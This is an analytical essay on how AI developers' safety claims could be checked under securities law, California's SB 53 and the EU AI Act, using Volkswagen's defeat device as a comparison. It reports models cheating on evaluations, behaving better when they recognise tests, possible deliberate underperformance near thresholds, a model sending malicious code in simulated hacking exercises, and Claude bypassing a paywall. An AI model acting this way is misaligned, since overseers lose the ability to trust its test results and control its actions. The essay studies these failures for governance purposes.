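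Suppose Anthropic knew before November 18 that a customer was about to cancel a large contract because Claude had deleted its files. If SEC rules required the company to disclose that as a known threat to its revenue, buyers of its shares could sue under Section 11 even if Anthropic had said nothing about the customer. If the same thing happened in 2027 and Anthropic left it out of a quarterly report, investors would have to show that the omission made something Anthropic did say misleading, and prove scienter, though the SEC could still act on the omission.

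#### Warning about something that has already happened

A warning can mislead people if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let part of the investors' suit proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question.

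Anthropic warned in its filing that its models could act against a user's intentions, for instance by gaining access to other organisations' systems, CBS News reported. On the same day, it disclosed that Claude had got past a paywall to reach Georgia voter data without authorisation. Anyone could get the data by paying a fee, and Anthropic says Claude did not enter the state's voter registration system. This incident alone would probably be too minor to matter to investors, and Anthropic had three weeks to add it to the registration statement before the statement took effect. Investors would have a better argument if the company knew of dozens of similar incidents and disclosed only one.

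#### Forecasts

A 1995 law usually protects listed companies from paying damages to investors over a forecast if the company identified it as one and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investors fail to prove that the speaker knew it was false. This safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic cannot use it for the forecasts in its registration statement.

The exclusion has limited effect because judges had already developed a similar rule, called "bespeaks caution", which they still apply to initial offerings. Under this rule, warnings can make a forecast immaterial, but only if they are specific. That gives Anthropic one reason to list so many risks. Neither rule protects a false statement about the present. If Anthropic had falsely claimed that it monitored every internal test, a warning that its monitoring might fail in future would not have protected it.

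### Comparing the filing with the safety reports

An investor's lawyer would also look for mismatches between the filing and Anthropic's system cards, risk reports and summaries for California officials.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic presented itself differently to investors, mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating misaligned models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and downplaying how much it would give up for safety. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A warning that AI "could" pose existential risks may sound mild to a reader who knows that estimate.

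That contrast would make a weak lawsuit. Amodei's estimate is an opinion that anyone could have read before buying shares, and Anthropic can argue that it warned investors of the same outcome. A hidden test result would be much stronger evidence. Suppose Anthropic had told investors that its internal agents rarely bypassed monitoring, while a confidential summary for California recorded 40 cases in a quarter. A court would still need to know how many tasks the agents had carried out to decide whether "rarely" was false.

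Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing its risk reports but lets it remove sensitive details, such as information about its training methods. SB 53 also permits redactions. Neither would excuse Anthropic for omitting a material fact from a registration statement if the omission made another statement misleading. The company could describe technical details in general terms to protect them, but it could not call a safeguard reliable if the redacted passage showed that the safeguard had failed.

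### What private developers owe their investors

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but remains private, so it has no Section 11 liability to its shareholders. Rule 10b-5 still applies to OpenAI, because the rule covers any purchase or sale of a security. In 2018, the SEC charged Theranos, a blood-testing company that had never listed, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with fraud in raising more than $700 million from private investors. Holmes was later convicted of defrauding investors.

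A company that raises money only from wealthy or professional investors generally does not have to give them a prospectus. If these investors sue for fraud, they must also prove that they relied on the false statement, whereas buyers on a large public market can often ask a court to presume reliance because the share price reflects public information. A large investor in OpenAI can get around some of these difficulties with a contract. It could require the company to guarantee that a list of safety incidents is complete and to refund part of the price if it is not, even if the omission was innocent.

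### Losses that investors never feel

Investors' legal claims protect the value of their investment, so a lie about safety that never reduces the share price may leave them with nothing to claim. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that investors care about a misbehaving model partly because it could slow the company's growth (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026).

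Suppose a developer tells investors that its safeguards blocked 99.9% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, when the figure in its logs is 97%. Thirty times as many attempts got through as the company claimed. If the truth comes out but the shares stay above the offering price because customers keep buying its products, damages under Section 11 are zero. The people at risk from the weapon would have no claim under that law, since they bought no shares.

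A catastrophe under SB 53 could be financially small for Anthropic, because the law's threshold of $1 billion in damage is less than 0.1% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected before the listing. The share price could still fall by much more than that if investors feared new regulation or a loss of customers, and courts do not judge materiality by size alone. But the fall would reflect the company's expected losses, which include victims' losses only to the extent that the company might have to pay for them.

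So far, investors have mostly sued over exaggerated claims about what AI can do. Cornerstone Research, which tracks securities class actions, counted seven AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Many accused companies of overstating how well their AI worked or how much money it made. Such suits could discourage a developer from lying about a danger that threatens its sales, but they give it less reason to be honest about one that mainly threatens other people.

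The SEC can fill part of this gap because it does not have to prove that investors lost money. In March 2024, it fined two small investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. For some false statements in the sale of securities, it needs to prove only negligence. But it still has to show that a false statement would matter to a reasonable investor, who may care less about a biological weapon than the public does.

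Anthropic's legal form offers another, narrower route. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic warned investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve that purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least $2 million of a listed company's stock, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at $83, can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. They do not have to show that the share price fell.

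These suits are hard to win because the law protects a director's decision if it was informed, free of personal interest and one that a sensible person could have made. A director who believed falsified biology results and approved a release might not be at fault. Members of the public cannot sue under this duty, so somebody harmed by the model would have to find a shareholder willing to bring the case.

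## Biological risk: whether a developer's safety claim can be measured

A court could uncover falsified biology results from the original records, but a wrong conclusion drawn from genuine results is much harder to prove. In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It published supporting scores but has not said what score would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

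### What the thresholds mean

A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treated earlier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as having crossed that threshold.

The CB-2 threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

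The table compares these thresholds with those in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Not stated |
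| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Substitute for a world-leading specialist in novel weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Give meaningful extra help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable a highly dangerous novel threat, or do all the work without a human | Not stated |
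| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Reference scenarios |

Two competent testers could easily disagree about any of these. Suppose both find that 8% of novices complete a task with a model's help and 6% complete it without. Consistent with the policy, one tester could call the help significant because a third more people succeeded, while the other could call it trivial because 92% still failed. The baselines also differ, so the same model could look more helpful when compared with the tools of 2021 than with the AI models of 2023.

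Anthropic does use a number in its threshold for automated AI research, which a model can cross by doubling the pace of AI progress. METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic therefore couldn't rule out a doubling when it released Mythos 5.2, but the estimate was for a different internal model, so it did not settle the matter. A day after the release, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models. The number did not end the dispute, but it made the point of disagreement clear, and there is no equivalent number for biology.

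Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its August risk report then listed an updated threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version was narrower because it considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, and leaves out other ways a model could help. He expects laboratories to reword a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

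If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. It had already applied expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5, even though it placed that model below CB-2. The policy recommends much tighter security across the industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to that on its own.

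### How Anthropic reached its judgement

In the most informative test of Mythos 5.2, human experts used the model on research problems in two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Graders scored their reports. According to the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

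The graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, more than seven times the 16 hours participants had in mind. On that evidence, the model saves experts a great deal of time. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests the plans would probably not have worked.

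Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. It found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Participants also had trouble with the software around the model, so the exercise may have understated the danger from a team with better tools.

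No published formula turns these results into a verdict. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 in September, it explained that the model had not improved on several weaknesses Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. Someone had to decide which weaknesses were disqualifying and how much improvement would have been enough. The explanation is reasonable, since a specialist needs to be able to tell good ideas from bad ones, but it rests on that judgment. Anthropic admits in its scaling policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

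Outsiders would struggle to repeat these tests. MCNAIR's review of the Mythos 5.1 decision noted that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Human exercises are probably more realistic, but they are slow and expensive, and a second panel of graders might give different scores.

Outside testing also does not mean that an outsider has confirmed the developer's verdict. Help Net Security reported that METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) ran only five tasks over ten business days and covered only AI research, and METR said it was not verifying compliance with any Anthropic threshold.

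### A trial with 153 novices

A randomized trial avoids some of these problems because it compares people who have AI with similar people who do not. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each novice was in.

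Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the result is consistent with either no effect or a fairly large one. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates, calculated from those counts, runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have cut the success rate by almost 80% or nearly tripled it.

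The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect on completion. It had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if AI raised the success rate from about 7% to about 22% or more. Detecting a rise from 7% to 10% would have required about 2,700 novices.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including one on which 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The study does not prove that AI doesn't help novices, and the researchers did not claim that it did.

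The trial provides even less evidence about Mythos 5.2. It tested novices, who matter for CB-1, while CB-2 concerns well-funded teams with scientific training. The AI models in the trial were also more than a year old by November 2026. The graders estimated that one Anthropic model saved 8.4 working days and that another, released only seven weeks later, saved 15. Hong and colleagues needed about three months for the laboratory work alone. A law that required such a trial before every release would delay each model by months. If the law allowed release first, the results would often concern a model that its developer had already replaced.

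### What a clean test can rule out

Developers also test whether their safeguards stop people from getting dangerous help. A good safeguard may have no failures in these tests, but that does not show that it will never fail.

If the true failure rate is p and testers make n independent attempts, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

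After 300 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Testers would need 3,000 such attempts to bring that upper bound down to 0.1%, and 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01%.

Expert exercises are far smaller. If we count each of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario as an independent attempt and assume that none produced a workable plan, the upper bound on the success rate is about 17%. Some participants worked in teams, so there were fewer independent attempts and the real bound is higher.

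The bound also assumes that the test attempts are a fair sample of real use. If testers made their 300 prompts by rewording 30 requests ten ways each, and the safeguard tends to treat all ten versions alike, they have closer to 30 independent attempts and a bound closer to 10%.

A bigger problem is that attackers' requests may differ from the ones testers use. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said that people who misuse its models for biology rarely ask outright for a weapon and instead seek specialised help in small steps (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). Suppose a safeguard blocked all 300 direct requests in a test, but 90% of real attempts are gradual and 20% of those succeed. The overall failure rate is then at least 18%, although the test put it at no more than 1%. Testing more direct requests would tighten that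 bound but not correct it, because gradual attempts would still be untested.

Attackers also reuse and share methods that work, so past averages are a poor guide to the next attempt. Test results are a poor guide too if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Failures can be difficult to count. Vaccine researchers use many of the same methods as someone making a pathogen more dangerous, so two graders could read the same answer and disagree about whether the safeguard had failed.

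### Is the science ready for legislation?

The experts who advised California thought that AI evaluation was not yet a rigorous science, and evidence from biology strongly supports them. Götting and colleagues (2025) tested expert virologists and AI models on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work. The virologists answered about 22% of the questions in their own fields correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44%. But in Hong and colleagues' trial that summer, most novices with AI could not finish the core tasks, so o3's score did not show that AI could turn novices into capable virologists. A legal limit on the test score would have relied on a measure of something real, but not of the danger that lawmakers cared about.

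Tests can also miss a sudden change. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's methods would provide a warning before a later model crossed the CB-2 threshold. If such a test were legally sufficient, developers could pass it and the public might stop worrying too early.

The opposing view is that some capabilities can already be measured well enough. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark for finding security flaws, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. With that many cases, the sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. Two testers who used the same cases and software should get similar scores. Because all the flaws were public, they might still disagree about whether a model had seen the answers in training, but they could measure that effect by adding unpublished flaws.

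A legal test doesn't have to measure danger perfectly. California already uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to decide which developers SB 53 covers. The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but companies can count them. A law could similarly require an outside review of any model that scores above a set threshold on a fixed biology or hacking test. If a harmless model exceeded the threshold, its developer would spend some time and money on the review, but the model wouldn't be banned.

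Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, take a position between these two. They want outside auditors to begin checking developers' claims now, and to define their own metrics where necessary instead of accepting the company's. But they concede that the two most demanding of their four audit levels are not yet feasible, including the highest, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

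The case against legislating is persuasive for a threshold like CB-2. If a statute used the phrase "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", people would still dispute whether a model meets it, but in court rather than inside Anthropic. The case is much weaker against requiring any measurement at all. A law could require every developer to run the same fixed test and publish the score, without specifying what overall conclusion to draw from it.

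A law could also require developers to write down, before testing a model, which results would change their decision. This needs no scientific agreement, and it would answer Mowshowitz's complaint about missing trigger numbers. But companies could set those numbers comfortably high, or adjust a model until it scored just below them. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 at AI research to stay under its twofold limit. His evidence is thin, mainly that METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research, but any numerical threshold gives developers a reason to do this.

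### What a court could find false

Several parts of the Mythos 5.2 claim could be proved false with ordinary evidence. If Anthropic never ran the expert exercise, or ran it with eight people in each scenario instead of 16, chat logs and payment records would show it. One grading sheet with a 7 out of 10 for feasibility would contradict the statement that no report had scored above 3. A court could also check whether Anthropic tested the version it released, and whether it left out a second exercise that had worse results.

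A court could partly check the estimate of 15 working days. It could add up the graders' answers and see whether Anthropic reported them correctly, but it could not easily decide whether the work would have taken 15 days without the model, because nobody did it that way.

The overall judgement is an opinion, so it would be much harder to prove false. Under SB 53, California could argue that the judgement was unreasonable even if it was sincere. Anthropic would point to the feasibility scores, and the state would point to the time saved and the doubts the company had expressed about Mythos 5. Each side could find a respectable biologist to testify in its favor. Even an attack by someone who had used Mythos 5.2 might not resolve the question, since the attacker might already have had the expertise that the model supposedly replaced.

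A rule written in advance would give the court a firmer basis for judging the company's claim. Suppose Anthropic had recorded before the exercise that a feasibility score of 5 would put a model over CB-2. If a report then scored 5 and the company still announced that the model fell short, the state could show with two documents that Anthropic had departed from its own rule. The company would have to explain why it changed its mind, and a court can test that explanation against emails and meeting notes without deciding how dangerous the model is.

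## Volkswagen's diesel cars: what an exact test secures

Under American emissions law, courts can judge every new car against a rule written in advance. When Volkswagen began selling "clean diesel" cars in the United States in the 2009 model year, regulators had already specified which pollutant to measure, the limit on it, the laboratory test, and the certificate each model needed before it could be sold. Volkswagen's engineers used the published details of the test to cheat on it.

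### The limit, the test and the software

The pollutant was nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and lung disease. The cars had to meet the federal Tier 2 standards, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*. The standards limited these models to 0.07 grams of NOx per mile over 120,000 miles of use. Technicians measured emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a stationary car runs through a published sequence of speeds.

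Volkswagen started designing the engine in 2006, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. When its engineers realised they couldn't meet the limit and still attract enough buyers, they wrote software that recognised the test's published driving sequence. The car met the limit during the test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls and the car emitted up to 40 times the limit, or about 2.8 grams per mile. In 2014 the engineers improved the software by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody needs to steer a car being tested on rollers.

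Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so neither the instruments nor road driving could explain the Volkswagens' results. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reported that the researchers found high emissions in cars with two different kinds of emission control, so a single faulty part was also an unlikely cause.

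Volkswagen gave regulators innocent technical explanations for more than 18 months. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims over about 590,000 cars. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost, including repairs and buybacks, at about $21 billion, or roughly $35,600 per car.

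The regulator's leverage came partly from how easily it could count violations. Each uncertified car was a separate violation of the Clean Air Act, with a maximum civil penalty of $37,500, so Volkswagen faced up to about $22 billion in penalties for 590,000 cars. California has no equally clear way to count any violations in OpenAI's statements about its sandboxes.

### A true score and a false application

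Volkswagen's laboratory results were accurate. The cars emitted less than 0.07 grams per mile on the rollers, so a law that required only a truthful test score would not have caught the company.

Two other rules covered Volkswagen's software. A manufacturer applying for a certificate had to describe any device that changed how the emission controls worked. The law also banned "defeat devices", which make the controls less effective in normal driving, with narrow exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen had left the software out of its applications. Once investigators knew about it, they could prove the omission by comparing the application with the car's code, without having to show that the extra NOx had harmed anyone.

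The exact limit still mattered because it gave the researchers something to compare their road measurements with. If the cars had emitted 1.5 times the limit, Volkswagen could have blamed hills or cold weather, but no such explanation was plausible at 35 times the limit. Intent was also unusually easy to prove, because software that recognises a government test and changes the car's emissions has no obvious honest purpose.

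#### The investors' cases

Investors recovered much less than the government. Buyers of Volkswagen's American depositary receipts (US-traded certificates that represent foreign shares) settled a securities-fraud suit for $48 million in 2018, about 1% of what Volkswagen agreed to pay in the plea and the civil settlements announced with it. Most of the company's shares traded in Germany, where US securities law does not apply, so the small sum is little indication of how strong the evidence was.

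Although Volkswagen had confessed to the crime, a pension fund that had bought its bonds in a private offering still needed evidence that it had relied on what the company said or left out. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the fund could not ask the court to presume it had relied on Volkswagen's silence, because the fund had also accused the company of making false statements.

### Testing on the road

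A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests for defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). The agency could now test a car in any conditions a driver might reasonably meet, and it did not tell manufacturers which it would choose. Under its settlement, Volkswagen had to test its own cars with the same type of portable equipment that had caught it.

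The European Union was already preparing an on-road test and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. Road results vary with traffic, weather and the instruments, so the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. An on-road test is harder to cheat but less precise. It would easily catch a car emitting 35 times the limit, but might pass one that emitted 1.8 times the limit because its maker had cheated.

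An AI regulator could likewise keep a published test for comparing models and add variations that developers do not see in advance. But a surprise test works on a car because the software can't detect it, whereas many AI models can detect that they are being tested.

### AI models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

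These scores show what a model can do when asked, not whether it suspects a test unprompted or acts on that suspicion. The evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. The episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. In one of them, the model guessed that the right answer might be to refuse, but still carried out the instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

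Even a modest effect could distort a published score. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes the situation is real. Its measured failure rate would be 2%, a fifth of the rate in real use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem in October 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had no part in the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never. However, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs whether its alignment was being tested, while the newer Anthropic models considered this far more often. The researchers could not tell how much of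 the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it said its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. Because a test may overstate or understate the danger, a regulator can't simply add a safety margin to every score, as the EU did for cars.

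Some evaluators respond by claiming less. AISI found in April 2026 that two Anthropic models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, but said it couldn't rule out that they had behaved well because they knew they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that another evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model said so often that it suspected a test that the results would have been unreliable.

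A technical fix may be possible. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is a little like disconnecting the Volkswagen's steering sensor before putting the car on the rollers. To do this, an outside tester would need access to the model's internals, which developers rarely give.

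There is also no settled way yet to measure test awareness itself. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of the models they tested could change depending on which AI model had produced the real-use records. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless the kind of awareness measured is specified.

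### When a model cheats and nobody told it to

Models also cheat on tests to get better scores. METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. R&D World reported that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. OpenAI could have truthfully published any of them if it stated the scoring rule, so a legal metric would need a rule, set in advance, for how to treat cheating.

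Volkswagen's employees planned the deception, whereas nobody seems to have planned the cheating reported in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model tested for cheating on hacking tasks attempted it at least some of the time, though none had been prompted to. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone.

The difference matters in court because an investor would struggle to prove scienter if a developer published a genuine score without knowing that its model had recognised the test, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. California could still sue under its Unfair Competition Law.

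Suppose a developer's staff know about the problem. They find that a model fails 1% of the tests it recognises and 12% of those it doesn't, and the company publishes only the 1%. The number is true, but the company now knows that it is misleading. Anthropic reduced this risk for Mythos 5, and later for Mythos 5.2, by disclosing that the model had significant awareness of tests and did not always voice it.

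In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where it came second. Meta released a different version to developers. It had labelled the LMArena entry as experimental, which would make a fraud claim difficult, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Assigning blame would be harder still if a developer trained a model repeatedly on similar safety tests because its scores kept rising. The model might learn to recognise tests rather than to behave well, even though nobody had written software to cheat. A prosecutor would need evidence that staff had noticed, such as an email warning that the improvement disappeared in real use. A company that trained its model to stop saying when it suspected it was being tested, so that the test would look more reliable, would be much closer to what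 Volkswagen did.

### Computing power as a legal measure

AI law already contains one exact number, SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations. The EU uses a lower one.

An inspector can check this number against the developer's training records or its chip records. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens with every parameter in use for each token, needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Running 50,000 chips for 70 days, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, also gives about 1.2 × 10^26. A developer that reported a tenth of that would have to falsify both sets of records.

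But training compute measures how much computation went into training a model, not how safe the model is. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so their training compute is essentially the same, even though one gives an attacker more help than the other.

Compute isn't a stable measure of capability either. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the compute, and remain outside SB 53. Developers can also train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. The compute a model uses after training matters too, since AISI found that raising the limit on that compute during tests changed the capability it measured.

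SB 53 uses the threshold only to decide who must make disclosures, so the developer of a harmless model above it faces little more than extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because a developer can avoid the law without lying by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations.

### When a legal proxy fails

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines rules, such as a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit, that rely on an imperfect stand-in for what lawmakers care about. Some driving below the limit is dangerous and some above it is safe, but police can enforce it far more consistently than an order to "drive safely". Borrowing terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, the article calls a rule overinclusive if it covers conduct that its purpose does not, and underinclusive if it misses conduct that it should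 cover.

Rules that cover too little leave gaps that people can exploit openly. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed missiles that entered space and came down before completing a circle of the Earth. In 1992 the US Congress required royalties on digital music recorders but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. A record industry group later sued the maker of an early MP3 player. A federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the device because it copied from a hard drive, and acknowledged that this would leave the law with little effect.

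The opposite error can turn ordinary people into criminals. Read literally, the federal ban on accessing a computer "without authorization" could cover anyone who shares a password with a spouse. Courts narrowed it only after prosecutors had charged several people for breaking a website's terms or their employer's computer rules.

The laboratory emissions test was also an incomplete proxy for what lawmakers cared about, the air people breathe, because it did not measure emissions on the road. The ban on defeat devices covered much of this gap because it applied to normal driving. A similar rule for AI could forbid developers from knowingly making a model behave more safely in tests than in ordinary use. It would apply to a developer who cheated deliberately, as Volkswagen did, but not to one whose model had learned to recognise tests on its own.

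The article advises lawmakers to use fewer proxies, review them often and state a rule's purpose in its text. California has adopted part of this advice. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes, though only the legislature can make them. A statement of purpose would help less with a numerical threshold, because a judge can use one to interpret an ambiguous word such as "vehicle" but not to read 10^26 as 10^25.

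## The EU AI Act's power to set and check safety measures

The European Union's compute threshold is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's. The EU's AI Act requires a company that trains a model above this threshold to assess and reduce the model's dangers, which goes beyond following a safety plan of the company's own choosing. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also had the power to test the model and fine the company. But the Act does not define what level of danger is unacceptable, and for now companies set the numerical limits themselves.

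### What the Act requires of the most powerful models

The Act calls a developer a "provider" and a model such as Claude or GPT a "general-purpose AI model". The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission's examples of such risks include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

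Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to this group. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. That argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so staying just under it doesn't guarantee that a developer avoids the rules.

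activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the four extra duties. Providers must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. A provider cannot loosen these duties by editing its own framework, as it can under SB 53. They are also vague. The Act doesn't say how much risk may remain after mitigation, or which protocols count as standardised.

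### Asking, testing and fining

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can start with a written request under Article 91 for the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act and any other information needed to check compliance. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

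Because the fines cover "incomplete" information, a provider can be fined for omitting a single test result if the AI Office asked for all of them and the omission was careless or deliberate. Leaving a result out of a voluntary submission to an American agency may not be a crime.

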